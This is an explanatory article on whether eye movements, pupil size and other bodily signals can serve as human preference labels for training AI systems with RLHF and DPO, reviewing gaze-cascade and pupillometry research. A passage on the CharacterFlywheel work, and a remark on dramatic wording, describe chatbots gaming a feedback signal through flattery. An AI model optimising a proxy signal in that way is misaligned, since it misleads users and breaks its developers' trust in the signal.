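# Eye, nerve and brain measurements as labels of human preference for AI outputs

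## What is a preference label, and how could the body supply one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a clear explanation or a convincing picture, but people can tell a better one from a worse one. A preference label records that a person judged one output better than another, or judged a single output good or bad. Developers pay annotators for labels and collect more from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers.

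A smaller line of research tries to infer the judgement from bodily responses instead. People tend to look longer at the option they go on to choose, and their pupils widen and their palms sweat when something provokes emotion. The brain produces a measurable response within a fraction of a second of noticing a mistake. If sensors could detect these responses and a statistical model could convert them into labels, an AI system might learn from everyone who reads its answers, including the many who never rate them.

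### How a label trains a model

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and an annotator picks A. A reward model, usually a language model altered to put out a single number, reads the question with each answer and gives the answers scores, r_A and r_B. The standard way to connect scores with choices, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons:

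P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.10 and B a score of 1.25. The difference is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/(1 + 0.43) is about 0.70, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 70% of the time. Scores of 102.10 and 101.25 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

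The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.36 if the annotator picked A and 1.21 if B. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which shifts the gap towards the chosen answer. The shift is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other answer, which is 0.30 if the label confirms the model's ranking and 0.70 if it contradicts it. If this ranking is correct, a mistaken label therefore shifts the gap more than twice as much as a correct one.

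Once the reward model works, it can score new answers without a person judging each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It compares the language model under training with a frozen copy of its earlier self, and takes as an answer's score

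r = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

where β is a constant that the developer sets. These scores go into the same Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 needs a difference of 8.5 between the two logarithms. That looks large, but if it spreads evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability of each token changes by only about 2%.

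In their standard form, both methods take as input which of two answers the annotator preferred, but not how sure the annotator was or which sentence decided the choice.

### Why look elsewhere for labels

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a click, a rating or a ranking, and it is scarce. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant and found 65 presses of the dislike button, or 0.16%, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding assistant rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks.

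Paid annotators fill the gap, but Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label at roughly $1, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI judge. Annotators also disagree about the same output, which *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for turning to eye movements. Because AI labels cost so little, a label from the body has to be worth collecting alongside them, as well as alongside human labels.

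A preference label can also leave out how sure the annotator was. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* that an annotator who weighed two pictures carefully and one who guessed produce identical records. Developers have caused some of this loss themselves. Lambert describes early RLHF projects that asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answers to a win or loss before training. Annotators can report their confidence with one more key press, so any sensor said to measure confidence should be compared with simply asking them.

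Implicit feedback is a person's judgement, inferred from behaviour or physiology that wasn't meant to express it. The earliest sources were behaviours such as clicks, copied text and skipped answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copied answer as the product of two hidden facts, that the user liked the answer and that they were inclined to act. A copy therefore implies approval, but we can infer very little from a missing copy. Users often copy good factual answers but seldom copy friendly conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

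Body measurements are attractive as labels because a working sensor returns a reading for every output, even if the person does nothing. But a widened pupil lacks the fairly fixed meaning of an action such as copying the output.

### From an output to a label

Getting a preference label from the body takes several steps, any of which can fail. A person sees an output and evaluates it, the evaluation sets off a bodily response, a sensor records the response, and a decoder (a statistical model that estimates the judgement from the recording) produces a label.

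People may label a response without evaluating it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers who asked chatbots questions. Some of the workers barely read the responses.

Even if the person evaluates the output, their body may still be responding to something else. Pupils shrink in bright light and widen with mental effort. Sweat glands react to heat and sudden noise. A reader may linger on a sentence because it is good or because it is confusing.

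Sensors add their own error. The laboratory eye tracker that Papadopoulos and colleagues used was off by 0.76 degrees on average, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is easily accurate enough to tell which of two pictures a person is looking at, but not which of two neighbouring lines of ordinary text. Webcams are less accurate, which is partly why Chang and colleagues enlarged their text and line spacing. They still dropped 24 of their original 83 workers after checking the gaze data and the workers' written summaries.

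Researchers train decoders on recordings of people whose judgements they already know, and the decoders may not work for anyone else. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many systems that detect a person's reaction to errors in recordings of brain voltage need separate calibration for each user, or adjustment while in use. A decoder's reported accuracy can also be too high. Chang and colleagues report that their decoder, which combined mouse and gaze data, picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, but they had selected its 50 input features using all their data, including the trials on which they then scored it. Without that selection, the figure was 61%. Some of the gap may be real, because removing useless features can improve a decoder, but 61% is the safer estimate.

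Finally, the label has to be matched to the right output. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up presses gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest answer. Slow bodily responses can also be matched to the wrong output, and the measurements differ greatly in speed. The table gives typical figures, with separate ones for the sensor and the body where the sensor is faster.

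| Measurement | What the sensor physically records | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Direction of the eyes, from camera images | A reading every few milliseconds in the laboratory (4 ms at 250 readings a second); a fixation, a pause of the eye on one place, usually lasts 100 ms or more |
| Pupil | Diameter of the pupil, usually from the same camera | A reading every few milliseconds; the response to a mental event takes about a second or longer to peak |
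| Nerve conduction | Delay and strength of the impulse that follows an electrical pulse to a nerve | Fractions of a millisecond, counted from the pulse |
| Electrodermal activity | Electrical conductance of the skin, which rises as sweat glands fill | Response begins 1 to 3 seconds after the event and takes several seconds to fade |
| Facial muscles | Voltage from muscle fibres under electrodes on the brow and cheek | Milliseconds for the signal; reactions typically appear within the first second |
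| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in a magnetic signal that depend on blood oxygenation across the brain | An image every 1 to 2 seconds; the blood response peaks about 5 seconds after the event |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp, from large groups of brain cells active together | Milliseconds |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Near-infrared light that returns from the outer brain, which varies with blood oxygenation | Around ten readings a second; the same delay of about 5 seconds |

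When someone reads four words a second, the blood response to a phrase peaks when they are about twenty words past it. Analysts can correct for a known delay, but they also have to separate the responses to neighbouring sentences, which overlap.

Nerve conduction does not really belong in the table, although lists of bodily signals sometimes include it. In a nerve conduction study, the examiner supplies the impulse, so the result describes the condition of the nerve and does not show what the person thinks of a chatbot's answer.

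### Reliability and validity

A measurement must be both reliable and valid to be useful as a label, and the two properties are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistent its results are, which researchers often check by measuring the same people again (test-retest reliability). Validity is whether it measures what its users think it measures. For example, a recording of pupil size might be nearly identical on Monday and Thursday because the same pictures were equally bright on both days. The recording would be highly reliable but not a valid label of preference, because it would reflect the brightness of the pictures.

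Low reliability limits validity, though high reliability does not guarantee it. In classical test theory, the expected correlation between two measurements is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.5 and people's ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the limit is √0.4, or about 0.63, even if both reflect exactly the same underlying preference.

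Explicit feedback can lack validity too. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the models that predicted users' thumbs-up correlated well with the developers' ordinary reward model in a small check. But users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good-nights are common, so a chatbot trained to earn a high predicted thumbs-up could do so with flattery. The developers stopped training on the signal directly and kept it as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

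Chang and colleagues found that readers read the response on the left of the screen faster than the one on the right, and that their gaze settled on different parts of a response depending on which side it was on. A decoder could easily label such an effect of page layout as a preference. This makes it hard to accept Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' claim that eye tracking, unlike explicit feedback, does not suffer from human biases.

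### Why a decoder's accuracy cannot show that the body knows better

To build a decoder, researchers need examples with known answers, which they get by asking people. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, participants looked at two pictures, pressed a key for the one they preferred and rated their confidence. The decoder learned to predict the key press from the gaze, and its predictions matched the key press on 68% of trials. The confidence decoder's score likewise measures how well its predictions matched the participants' own ratings.

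Such a result cannot show that gaze reveals a truer preference than a key press does, because researchers used the key press as the correct answer when scoring the decoder. They scored the decoder as wrong on the 32% of trials where gaze and key press disagreed. If the person pressed carelessly on some of those trials and their gaze pointed to the picture they liked better, the decoder was right but was scored as wrong. Even a decoder with a perfect score would give researchers no information beyond the key presses.

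A decoder trained on many imperfect button presses can average out random errors, and so come closer to people's settled preferences than any single press does. But researchers can't show this by checking the decoder against the same imperfect presses, and averaging doesn't remove errors that most people share, such as favouring the longer answer. To show that body measurements reflect preferences more accurately than presses do, researchers would need an independent measure, such as which option people pick when they see the pair again a week later, or which answer solved their problem.

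A decoder that only agrees with stated choices could still be useful, because it could supply labels where nobody stated a choice.

### Replacing, weighting or locating

The most ambitious use of a bodily signal is to replace the label. Chang and colleagues did this when they trained language models with DPO on their decoder's predictions instead of the workers' own choices. This saves limited effort, because people still have to read the new answers while being recorded in every round of training. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the decoder is.

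A more modest use keeps the person's choice and weights it by confidence, which is easy to do with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the label is "A is better", the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training always pushes for a wider gap. If the label is "A is better, with 70% confidence", the loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 70%, so training stops widening the gap there. Weighting helps only if the signal tracks confidence. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the number of times people looked back and forth between the pictures separated high from lower confidence on 66% of trials, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. An error also does less damage here than it would if the signal replaced the choice, because a wrong weight makes a correct label count for too little but does not reverse it.

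A signal might also locate the part of an output that led to the label. A thumbs-down on a 400-word answer doesn't show whether the fault was one false date or the whole tone. Lambert describes process reward models, which score each step of reasoning, and training on feedback about individual tokens. A model can learn more from each answer with either method, but annotators have to do much more work. Eye tracking routinely provides measurements for each word, including the length of the first fixation, the total reading time and the number of fixations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues feed such measurements into a reward model, but theirs are synthetic, because another model predicts the reading times from the text without a human reader. A long reading time, whether recorded or synthetic, marks a place in the text but doesn't show whether the reader liked it. Readers slow down for both striking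 phrases and blunders, so the person's own label or some other signal is needed to tell them apart.

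## Do eye movements show which option a person will choose?

People who compare two options on a screen tend to look last at the one they choose, and the choice can often be decoded from this tendency alone. But the tendency is strongest in the last second before the person presses a key, and the key press provides the same label. The value of gaze as a label therefore depends on how well it predicts the choice before that last second, and on whether looking at an option reflects a preference for it or creates one.

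### How an eye tracker finds the point of gaze

A laboratory eye tracker shines infrared light at the face and films the eyes. Software then finds two things in each image: the pupil, which usually appears as a dark disc, and the glint, which is the light's reflection on the clear front surface of the eye. The pupil moves relative to the glint when the eye turns, but the two move together when the head shifts slightly, so the offset between them depends mainly on where the eye is pointing.

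The tracker needs calibration to convert this offset into a position on the screen. The person looks at a series of dots in known positions, and the software fits a formula that links each offset to its dot. The experimenter then shows more dots and measures how far the estimates miss them. Papadopoulos and colleagues calibrated with nine dots and checked with seven. Although participants had no chin rest, the average error hardly changed between the first half of a session (0.75 degrees) and the second (0.77). The error was 1 degree or less in 83% of the checks. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues repeated any calibration that was off by more than 1 degree and reported an average error below 0.5 degrees.

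A webcam has no infrared lamp, so its software estimates gaze from an ordinary image of the face in room light. At the usual 30 images a second, it gets three readings from a fixation of 100 milliseconds, while a tracker that takes 250 readings a second gets 25. Webcam errors are commonly a few degrees. An error of 3 degrees is about 31 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is tolerable for telling which of two large, widely spaced pictures someone is looking at, but it spans several lines of text.

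Both kinds of tracker lose data. The software can't find the pupil during a blink, and a drooping eyelid, heavy mascara or a reflection on glasses can hide it for longer. Sunlight contains infrared light, which can make the glint impossible to detect. People also look away. If they settle lower in their chairs after calibration, this adds an error that goes unnoticed without a new check. In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) corrected for this kind of drift before every trial.

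The tracker outputs a list of screen positions, which software groups into fixations. At 250 readings a second, the minimum fixation of 100 milliseconds is 25 readings, so the method that Papadopoulos and colleagues used starts by measuring the spread of the first 25. If the spread is within their limit of 1 degree, the software adds later readings one at a time until the spread exceeds the limit, then records the readings before that point as one fixation. If the first 25 readings are too spread out, it drops the earliest and tries again.

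Researchers then assign each fixation to the option it landed on. Suppose a person looks at the left picture for two fixations of 240 and 310 milliseconds, then at the right picture for one of 280, and then at the left again for one of 200. The left picture has three fixations, one revisit and a dwell time of 750 milliseconds. The right picture has one fixation and a dwell time of 280 milliseconds, and the person has switched between the pictures twice.

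### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one in their own time. The researchers aligned the trials at the key press and calculated how often, at each moment before it, people were looking at the face they went on to choose. This proportion started at about half and rose until the key press, reaching 83% for pairs of similar attractiveness. The researchers called this rise the gaze cascade. Only five people took part in each version of the task, and later descriptions of the result disagree about when the rise begins. *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* puts it at about 0.6 seconds before the choice, and *The Tell-Tale Look* puts it at about 1.6 seconds.

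Shimojo and colleagues explained the cascade as a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like, and looking at it makes them like it more, until a slight preference becomes a decision.

To test whether looking causes liking, the researchers controlled how long participants saw each face. They chose two faces that the participant had rated about equally and alternated them, showing one on the left for 900 milliseconds and the other on the right for 300, so that the participant had to keep moving their eyes. After six rounds (5.4 seconds for one face and 1.8 for the other), people chose the face shown longer 59.0% of the time. They chose it 59.2% of the time after twelve rounds, but after two rounds the figure was 51.2%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

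They then repeated the test with the same timing but without eye movements. People chose the face shown for longer 45.8% of the time when both faces appeared in the centre of the screen, and 49.8% of the time when they stared at the centre while the faces appeared on either side. Neither figure was reliably above chance. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that moving the eyes to a face makes people prefer it, and that exposure alone does not. The effect is modest, since viewing one face for three times as long as the other shifted the choice by only nine percentage points, between faces that were almost tied beforehand.

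The explanation also implies that the cascade should be specific to judgments of liking. Shimojo and colleagues found a weaker cascade when people chose the rounder face or the less attractive face, but later experiments often did not find this difference. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* lists several experiments in which the bias also appeared in purely perceptual decisions, and one in which people looked more at an item they were selecting because they did not want it. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* describes a simpler explanation, selective encoding, in which people spend longer taking in information relevant to a decision, whatever kind of decision it is.

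An annotator asked to pick the more dangerous of two answers will probably look at that one last. Gaze indicates which option a person is selecting, so interpreting it requires knowing what question they are answering. Someone browsing without a question in mind isn't selecting anything, and it's unclear what their last look would mean.

### A model in which looking affects the choice

Drift-diffusion models treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, and the person decides when the total reaches a threshold. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, added the assumption that an option counts for less while the person is looking at the other one. Their attentional drift-diffusion model updates the total V every millisecond:

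Looking left: V(t) = V(t−1) + d × (r_left − θ × r_right) + noise

Looking right: V(t) = V(t−1) + d × (θ × r_left − r_right) + noise

V starts at 0. The person chooses the left option if V reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. The values r_left and r_right are how much the person likes each option, d sets how fast V changes, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference.

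Krajbich and colleagues had 39 people rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then choose one snack from each of 100 pairs, knowing that they would eat one of their choices. They fitted a model in which a person gradually accumulates evidence for one snack over the other, giving less weight to the value of the snack they aren't looking at. In the best fit, that weight (θ) was 0.3, the constant that sets the speed of accumulation (d) was 0.0002, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond.

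Take a person who rates the left snack 7 and the right snack 8. While they look left, V rises by 0.0002 × (7 − 0.3 × 8), or 0.00092 per millisecond. While they look right, it changes by 0.0002 × (0.3 × 7 − 8), or −0.00118. Without noise, one decision might go like this:

| Looking at | Duration | Change in V | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 600 ms | +0.552 | 0.552 |
| Right | 300 ms | −0.354 | 0.198 |
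| Left | 872 ms | +0.802 | 1.000, so the person chooses left |

The person chooses the snack they like slightly less because they spent most of the time looking at it. If they had looked only at the right snack, V would have reached −1 in about 850 milliseconds. If θ had been 1, V would have fallen by 0.0002 per millisecond wherever they looked, and they would have chosen the right snack after five seconds.

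Noise can easily change the outcome. Over 1,772 milliseconds it adds up to a typical deviation of 0.02 × √1,772, or about 0.84, which is most of the distance to a threshold. This is consistent with people choosing the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time.

Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half of the trials and used it to predict the other half. It reproduced people's tendencies to choose the snack they looked at last and the snack they looked at longer. The strength of the effect varied between people. When they fitted the model to each person separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39 people.

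Two findings complicate the use of dwell time as a label. People looked at the left snack first 74% of the time, and those who did so more often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38). Reading habits may therefore affect both gaze and choice. The effect of looking also reverses for unpleasant options. If both snacks have a rating of −4, looking left changes V by 0.0002 × (−4 + 1.2), or −0.00056, which moves it towards the right snack. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* notes that in experiments, too, people choose an option more often if they look at it longer, unless they dislike it. A longer look at one of two bad answers might therefore mean that the person is less likely to choose it.

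### Does looking change the choice?

Pärnamets and colleagues tried to influence moral choices by controlling only when people had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two possible responses. The computer secretly picked one at random as the target. It waited until the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other response for at least 250, then removed both and asked for an immediate answer. The 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. In a repeat with 21 others, who could also answer before the prompt, participants chose it 55.4% of the time.

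When a participant didn't look at both responses for long enough, the prompt appeared after three seconds anyway. The researchers excluded these trials from the main analysis, along with trials in which the tracker had lost the participant's eyes. The excluded trials made up 15.8% of the first experiment and 9.9% of the second. Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018 and, according to Falandays and Spivey, argued that excluding these trials had produced the effect.

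Dropping trials that run out of time could make a prompt seem to influence people's choices when it doesn't. Suppose the target is chosen at random in 100 trials, and people favour it in 50, as expected by chance. Time runs out in 20 of the trials, mostly because the person already prefers the other response and barely glances at the target, so people favour the target in only 4 of those 20. In the remaining 80, they favour it 46 times, or 57.5%, even though the prompt influenced nobody.

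When Newell and Le Pelley included the timed-out trials, the effect on moral choices disappeared, though they found one for certain perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues had already reported that, with every trial included, their participants chose the target 53.8% and 53.3% of the time, both significantly above chance. Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants held firmer opinions on the questions. They therefore tested 56 students on questions that had split a pilot group about evenly. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time without the timed-out trials and 52.3% with them. On the timed-out trials alone, they chose it only 20.2% of the time, as Newell and Le Pelley's argument implies. The 52.3% was significantly above chance in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between questions (p = 0.087). These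 results leave an effect of two to four percentage points, or possibly no effect.

Even a real effect of this size wouldn't show that looking creates a preference. The computer controlled when people answered but let them look where they liked. If someone wavers between two responses and looks at whichever one they are considering, a well-timed prompt gets their answer while they lean towards the target.

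Krajbich himself co-wrote a more basic challenge to the attentional model. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalysed data from six snack-choice studies. They propose that people often decide silently, then look at the chosen option, and only then press the key, because a hand movement usually takes longer than an eye movement. In each trial, the eyes jump to the chosen snack at a single moment, but that moment varies, so averaging gaze across trials produces a smooth rise that looks just like the gaze cascade.

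Several findings support them. People kept shifting their gaze to the chosen snack after they had pressed the key to choose it. The attentional model predicts that the last look should matter more when both snacks have high ratings, because taking 70% off a large value removes more than taking 70% off a small one, but the last look didn't matter more. The model also predicts that the extra time people spend looking at the snack they choose should be greater when they had rated it lower than the other one, but it wasn't.

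Their explanation doesn't account for the effect of the first look. In trials with only two or three looks, a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, even though they looked at the other one afterwards. A model that combined both explanations also failed. Zylberberg and colleagues also had to assume that the eyes take about 0.35 seconds to move after the decision. They chose this value to match the size of the observed effects, but monkeys in simpler tasks take about 0.1 seconds.

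Looking probably has some influence on choosing. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing people's attention biased their perceptual choices in the way the attentional model predicts. But a meta-analysis of consumer choices cited by Zylberberg and colleagues found that such manipulations typically move choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%, which is hard to reconcile with discounting the value of whatever the person isn't looking at by 70%. A small influence is reassuring for labelling because it limits how much an eye-catching layout can alter the choice. However, if most of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision, gaze recorded before the decision can't provide much information about the choice.

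### Choosing between AI-generated images

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether these findings hold in a task like the one used to collect preference labels for image generators. Thirty people, with an average age of about 25, each judged 60 pairs of realistic AI-generated images from a pool of 150 pairs, for a total of 1,800 trials. At least ten people judged each pair. Participants saw the text prompt with both images, and after each choice they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had removed images with severe flaws, so the differences between the paired images were fairly subtle.

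The gaze cascade appeared again. People divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, then shifted toward the one they chose until they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

The researchers trained decoders on 23 gaze features and tested them on people whose data were not used in training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the decoder used | Accuracy in predicting the choice |
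|---|---|
| Last fixation only | 76% |
| All gaze features | 75.1% |
| All features except the last fixation | 67.6% (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 74.0%) |

The image a person looked at last predicted their choice as well as all the eye-movement data did. But the last fixation is nearly useless as a label, because it coincides with the key press, which records the choice without decoding error. Without the key press, the decoder would also have to estimate when the person had decided in order to identify the last fixation.

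The figure of 67.6% looks more promising, and Papadopoulos and colleagues take it as a sign that a bias towards the chosen image develops throughout the trial. On average, the chosen image received 2.30 seconds of viewing, 10.7 fixations and 3.3 revisits, compared with 2.13 seconds, 9.7 fixations and 2.9 revisits for the other image. These differences were very consistent across participants but small within a single trial. The chosen image received only 52% of the viewing time for the two images.

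The final second could account for the whole 0.17-second difference in dwell time between the chosen image and the other. If the eyes stay on the two images and the share of gaze on the chosen one rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second, it averages 65%, which gives the chosen image about 0.3 seconds more than the other. Removing the last fixation's location from the decoder leaves its duration in the total dwell time and the final visit in the count of revisits. To show that gaze reveals the choice earlier, the researchers would need to cut the last second or two from the recording and recalculate the features.

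The researchers say it may be premature to train reward models on gaze alone, because the accuracy is modest and the gaze cascade begins only a second before the person answers.

### Gaze as a measure of confidence

Confidence is a better target, because the key press doesn't already provide it. Papadopoulos and colleagues combined low and medium confidence into one "uncertain" group and tried to separate it from high confidence. Always guessing "uncertain" would be right 55% of the time.

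| What the decoder used | Accuracy in predicting confidence | Ranking score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between the images | 66.1% | 0.70 |
| All gaze features | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |

People switched their gaze between options more when they were less sure. This was not only because they took longer, since they also switched at a higher rate, with 0.38 switches per second at low confidence, 0.34 at medium and 0.31 at high. The gaze cascade did not differ significantly between confidence levels. This roughly fits Zylberberg and colleagues' explanation, because people look at their choice once they have made it, whether or not they are sure of it.

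Switching's advantage over response time is smaller than the accuracies suggest. The ranking score, which is the probability that a decoder correctly orders one confident and one uncertain trial picked at random, is 0.70 for switching and 0.66 for response time. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on where the decoder draws the line between the groups. Any computer can also record response time without a camera. The difference in switching is hard to see in a single trial, because over an average trial of 11 seconds the rates work out to about 4.2 switches for low confidence and 3.4 for high confidence.

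Besides weighting labels by confidence, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain ones out or sending them to a second reviewer. Review is the safest use for a decoder that is wrong a third of the time, because a false alarm leads to one extra judgement and no lost data.

Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't always work. One participant reported high confidence in 59 of 60 trials. A gaze measure would be most useful for an annotator like this, but the researchers had to exclude this person from the confidence analysis because the ratings hardly varied. They could instead test the measure against agreement between annotators, which doesn't depend on confidence ratings. With at least ten people judging every pair, they could check whether those who switch their gaze more often are also more likely to disagree with the majority.

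## Does a widening pupil mean that a person likes something?

Cameras that track gaze can usually measure pupil size too, but a widening pupil doesn't show that a reader likes a sentence any more than a long look does. In the 1960s the psychologist Eckhard Hess thought that pupils widen for pleasant things and narrow for unpleasant ones, but later experiments found that they widen for both. They also widen during difficult sums, surprises and decisions, and light can easily hide all of these effects.

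### How the pupil changes size

Two muscles in the iris change the size of the pupil. The sphincter circles the pupil and narrows it. The dilator runs outwards like the spokes of a wheel and widens the pupil by pulling back the inner edge of the iris. The parasympathetic nervous system, which keeps the body steady at rest, controls the sphincter, and the sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action, controls the dilator. The pupil can therefore widen because the dilator pulls or because the sphincter relaxes, and a camera records the same change in either case.

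Light has the largest effect on pupil size. In a typical light reflex, the pupil starts to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on and reaches its smallest size by about 1.5 seconds (Mathôt, 2018, *Pupillometry*). After the light goes off, the pupil can take many seconds to return to its earlier size. Its diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres, so it lets in 16 times as much light at its widest as at its narrowest. The pupil also narrows when a person looks at something close.

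A task-evoked pupil response is the small change in pupil size that follows a mental event. Bényei and Pajkossy (2026), in *Investigating the test–retest reliability and behavioral correlates of pupil responses*, give its size as 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres, which is less than a tenth of the pupil's full range. The response begins no sooner than about 0.22 seconds after its cause and peaks after one to two seconds, according to *Pupillometry as a measure of cognitive load in mental rotation tasks*.

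These small changes interest neuroscientists because they seem to track activity in the locus coeruleus, a tiny group of brainstem cells that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that raises alertness. *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation* (Joshi and colleagues, 2016) reports that in monkeys these cells tended to fire before the pupil widened, by an average of 335 milliseconds. But activity in several connected regions also tracked the pupil, and *More than Meets the Eye* (Costa and Rudebeck, 2016) warns that the cause of the link isn't straightforward.

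Pupil size is also only loosely related to activity in the locus coeruleus. *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity* (Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that in mice, wider pupils followed larger bursts of firing, but only the largest dilations, fewer than one in ten, allowed an accurate estimate of the firing on a single occasion. Stimulating the cells in the same way in two sessions often produced different pupil responses. *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus* (Thompson, Joshi and Gold, 2026) found that in monkeys, the relation between the pupil's resting size and its brief responses doesn't predict the corresponding relation in the locus coeruleus. Averaging over many trials helps, but a preference label usually has to come from a single trial. Even a perfect measurement of these cells' activity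 wouldn't reveal a preference, because they also respond to waking, pain and novelty.

### Hess's claim and its fate

In 1960 Hess and Polt showed five pictures to four men and two women. *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) gives the original figures. A picture of a partly naked woman increased the area of the men's pupils by 18% and the women's by 5%. For a partly naked man, the increases were 7% for the men and 20% for the women, and for a mother with a baby, 5% for the men and 25% for the women.

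Hess also reported that pupils narrowed when people saw unpleasant pictures. The summary of his 1965 *Scientific American* article, *Attitude and Pupil Size*, presented the pupil's response as a measure of emotions and attitudes. If he had been right, a pupil recording could have replaced both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Hess's evidence was weak because he tested six people, reported no statistical analysis and didn't document how he controlled brightness. When de Winter and colleagues rebuilt his equipment, they found that the projector went dark for about a second between slides, so pupils widened and then narrowed again as the next slide appeared. Hess had discarded the first and last second of each recording, which would have reduced this problem, but he had no way to correct for differences in brightness within a picture. Another researcher, Janisse, pointed out in 1977 that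 if a picture shows a pale man in dark trousers, someone who looks at the trousers will have wider pupils than someone who looks at the face.

Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, separated the effects of pleasantness and arousal (the intensity of an emotion) on pupil size. They showed 27 students 96 pictures of people, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures had similar arousal ratings. The researchers converted all the pictures to greyscale and matched the brightness of the three groups. From about two seconds after a picture appeared, pupils were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures wasn't significant (p = 0.09), and the most arousing pictures in those two groups had equivalent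 effects.

Sweating followed the same pattern as pupil size. Of the three measures, only heart rate distinguished unpleasant pictures from both pleasant and neutral ones. It fell by 1.76 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, 0.87 for pleasant ones and 0.81 for neutral ones.

Unpleasant things can widen the pupil more than pleasant ones when the two are not matched for arousal. *As Far as the Eye Can See* reports this result for images and sounds, and suggests that the unpleasant ones may have been more arousing. In such cases, a decoder that used widening as a sign of approval would pick the output that people disliked.

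The replication by de Winter and colleagues also contradicted Hess's findings. They showed ten photographs to 182 students, and men's and women's pupils differed in the way Hess had described for only one photograph. They then showed line drawings to 147 other students, because thin lines on a grey background barely change the brightness. Drawings of naked men and naked women widened the pupils of both sexes by about 5 to 6%, while drawings of babies, mothers with babies and landscapes changed them by less than 1%.

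Pupils also widened more for arousing words than for calm ones, and the arousing words included both pleasant ones, such as "party", and unpleasant ones, such as "demon". A chatbot could probably widen its readers' pupils by using dramatic words, whether or not its answers were good.

### Effort and surprise

Thinking hard widens the pupil even without emotional arousal. In 1966, Kahneman and Beatty asked people to remember strings of digits and found that their pupils were wider when the strings were longer, according to *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal*.

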